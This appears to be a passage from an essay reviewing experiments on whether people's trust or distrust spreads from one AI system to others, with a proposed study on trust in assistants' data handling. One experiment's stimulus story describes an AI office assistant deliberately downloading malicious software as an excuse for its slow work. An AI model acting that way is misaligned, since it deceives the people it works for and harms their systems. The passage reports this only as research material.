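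People expected the second algorithm to fail more than the second person (5.32 versus 4.84). The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a random reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a random reader of the story about a person about 60% of the time. The effect was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology, and larger in several of the other experiments. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans. People rated algorithms that do such jobs as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than the people who do them (4.46).

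Both halves of the sample had read about a failure, so this comparison can't show how much the story changed anyone's expectations. People may already have expected more mistakes from algorithms before reading it. To reduce this problem, the researchers told everyone in some experiments that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong.

Another experiment gives better evidence of carry-over. Some participants also read that different states' algorithms come from different contractors and have very little in common. They rated the second algorithm's chance of failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who hadn't read this. If the first algorithm's failure hadn't affected people's estimates, learning that the two algorithms were unrelated shouldn't have lowered those estimates. The wording was heavy-handed, though, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

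In an experiment with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same failure to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of another failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They mostly thought that humans had made the brand's mistake. Managers usually make the decision to sell customers' data, as they did at General Motors, so a data scandal may damage trust in other companies less than a software fault damages trust in other algorithms.

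In all of these experiments, the second system did much the same job as the first. Manoli and colleagues tested a wider jump, and they included a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing. In their story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the harmless version, it downloads ordinary software. People then rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely others of its kind were, from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the malicious version:

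| Wrongdoer and group | Rise for the wrongdoer | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the wrongdoer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, and chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| A human, and personal assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| A named AI, and AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| A named human, and humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

The first two rows come from an experiment with 720 people and the last two from another with 684. In the first experiment, the rise for chatbot assistants wasn't clearly larger than the rise for human ones. In the second, one malicious AI lowered the reputation of AIs in general by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, while one malicious human barely changed the reputation of humans in general.

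That is a large effect, but a smaller share carried over to AIs in general than to chatbots. This suggests that carry-over weakens as the group gets broader, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. People who rate "AIs, in general" just after reading about an AI assistant are also probably thinking of other assistants, so their answers don't show what they would now think of a robotaxi.

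People also started with a better opinion of AIs than of humans. Even participants who read about the malicious AI rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than participants who read the harmless human story rated humans (4.05). The double standard that Manoli and colleagues describe concerns how far people generalise, not how badly they think of AIs overall.

Both sets of experiments used invented or edited stories. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) instead had people work with what they believed was a single AI and see its mistakes for themselves, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in random order. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. After every round, participants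 saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

People partly carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task expecting accuracy 10 percentage points higher than another person did began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this difference may come from people who choose high numbers on every slider, though the statistical model partly allows for that. Within a task, people changed their estimates only about half as fast as the evidence justified, so a mistaken first impression would last for a while.

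Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would reset these beliefs between tasks, which seems too strict. If an assistant is bad at grammar, its maker may have been careless about other things too, so some carry-over is reasonable for a user who doesn't know that researchers set the assistant's accuracy on each task separately. Carry-over between systems from different makers is harder to justify, but it seems to happen too. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

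None of these experiments tests whether a car's failure affects how people judge an assistant's handling of data. They test whether attitudes carry over from one benefits algorithm to another, from one assistant to chatbots or AIs in general, and from one task to the next with the same AI. The unreported comparison in Scharowski's data comes closest because it goes from a car to a chatbot, but it covers trust in the chatbot's answers rather than its data handling. Going from a car crash to data handling changes both the product and the kind of failure, and the evidence so far gives no estimate of how much of people's attitudes would carry over.

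### Why people judge the same data differently

The review by Biały and colleagues found that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for, which seems to be evidence against attitudes carrying over from one system to another. For example, people's views differ between settings they associate with care and fairness, such as healthcare, and settings they associate with control, such as policing.

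But a difference in averages doesn't rule out a general attitude. Everyone could trust driverless cars two points less than medical AI, and the correlation between the two could still be perfect. Most of the studies in the review asked different people about different things, so they can show the gap between the averages but not the correlation.

The review also includes few studies of cars or chatbots. Of its 251 studies, 10 covered automated vehicles and 16 covered generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, while 99 were about AI in general. Biały and colleagues searched for studies that mentioned AI by name, and many researchers who study driverless cars don't use the term. By comparison, the largest review of driverless-car acceptance combined 107 studies.

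The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives a more precise account of why the setting matters for personal data. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people expect information to be passed on according to the rules of the setting in which they shared it, and that privacy depends on following those rules rather than on secrecy. She calls this contextual integrity. Whether a transfer respects the rules depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

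Few people would object if a car sent its driver's location at two in the morning to an ambulance after a crash, but many would object if it sent the same location to an insurer that raised the driver's premium because late-night driving is risky. The data, the car and the driver are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms differ.

The surveys of assistants' users fit this well. British users were far more worried about credit agencies buying predictions based on their conversations than about the company training its models on those conversations. The same people answered both questions about the same product, so a general attitude to AI can't explain the gap. It might still explain why some users were more worried than others about each use.

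On Nissenbaum's account, by contrast, someone who was angry that General Motors sold driving data to brokers should be just as angry if an AI company sold conversations to brokers, because the transfer breaks a similar rule. A robotaxi driving into a construction zone would give that person no reason to distrust an AI assistant with their data. Tolerance could carry over in the same way, as it did for drivers who excused their cars' monitoring because their phones already tracked them.

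AI assistants are a hard case for the theory because they don't belong to one setting. Someone might ask the same chatbot about a recipe, an employment contract and a panic attack. People might expect it to follow the rules of a search engine, a lawyer or a therapist, and those rules differ a great deal. This also makes the theory hard to test, since a researcher can usually find a setting whose rules explain whatever people said. For a fair test, researchers would have to state which rule they expect people to apply before asking them the question.

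### A study that could decide between the explanations

People probably have some general attitude to AI. Those familiar with it are a little more favourable to several of its uses, and one AI's misconduct can harm the reputation of AIs in general. But the party differences and the gap between attitudes to training a model and to selling predictions to a credit agency are hard to explain unless people also judge each use separately. Nobody has measured how much the general attitude and the separate judgements each contribute when people decide whether to trust an assistant with their data.

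A survey could start by asking the same people four questions in the same words: how far they trust a robotaxi to drive, its company to handle passengers' data, an assistant to answer correctly, and its company to handle users' data. The pattern of correlations with the last answer would then separate three explanations:

| Correlation of trust in the assistant's data handling with trust in... | If a general attitude to AI decides | If people judge each product | If people judge each use of data |
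|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi's driving | High | Low | Low |
| The robotaxi company's data handling | High | Low | High |
| The assistant's answers | High | High | Low |

Real results would be less tidy, but their relative sizes would still be informative. Researchers should ask the questions on different days, so that a bad mood doesn't lower all four answers. They should also ask about something without any obvious AI, such as a bank's handling of its customers' records. If trust in the bank predicted trust in the assistant as well as any other answer did, the shared attitude would be about institutions or data and have little to do with AI.

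Correlations can't show that one system's failure changes opinions of another, so the study would also need an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign each person one of three news stories: a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, a robotaxi company sells its passengers' travel histories, or a robotaxi company opens a new depot. Everyone would then rate an AI assistant's data handling and decide whether to let it read their real calendar in return for a small payment. With about 400 people per story, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on the ratings. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

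If the crash lowered trust in the assistant's data handling as much as the data sale did, the best explanation would be a general attitude toward AI systems. If only the data sale lowered it, people would be judging how companies use data, whatever the product. If neither story made a difference, either people would be judging each product separately or the stories would have been too mild. The assistant should come from a company with no connection to the robotaxi. Otherwise, a Waymo crash might make people less willing to share their calendars with Gemini only because it lowered their opinion of Alphabet, which owns both.
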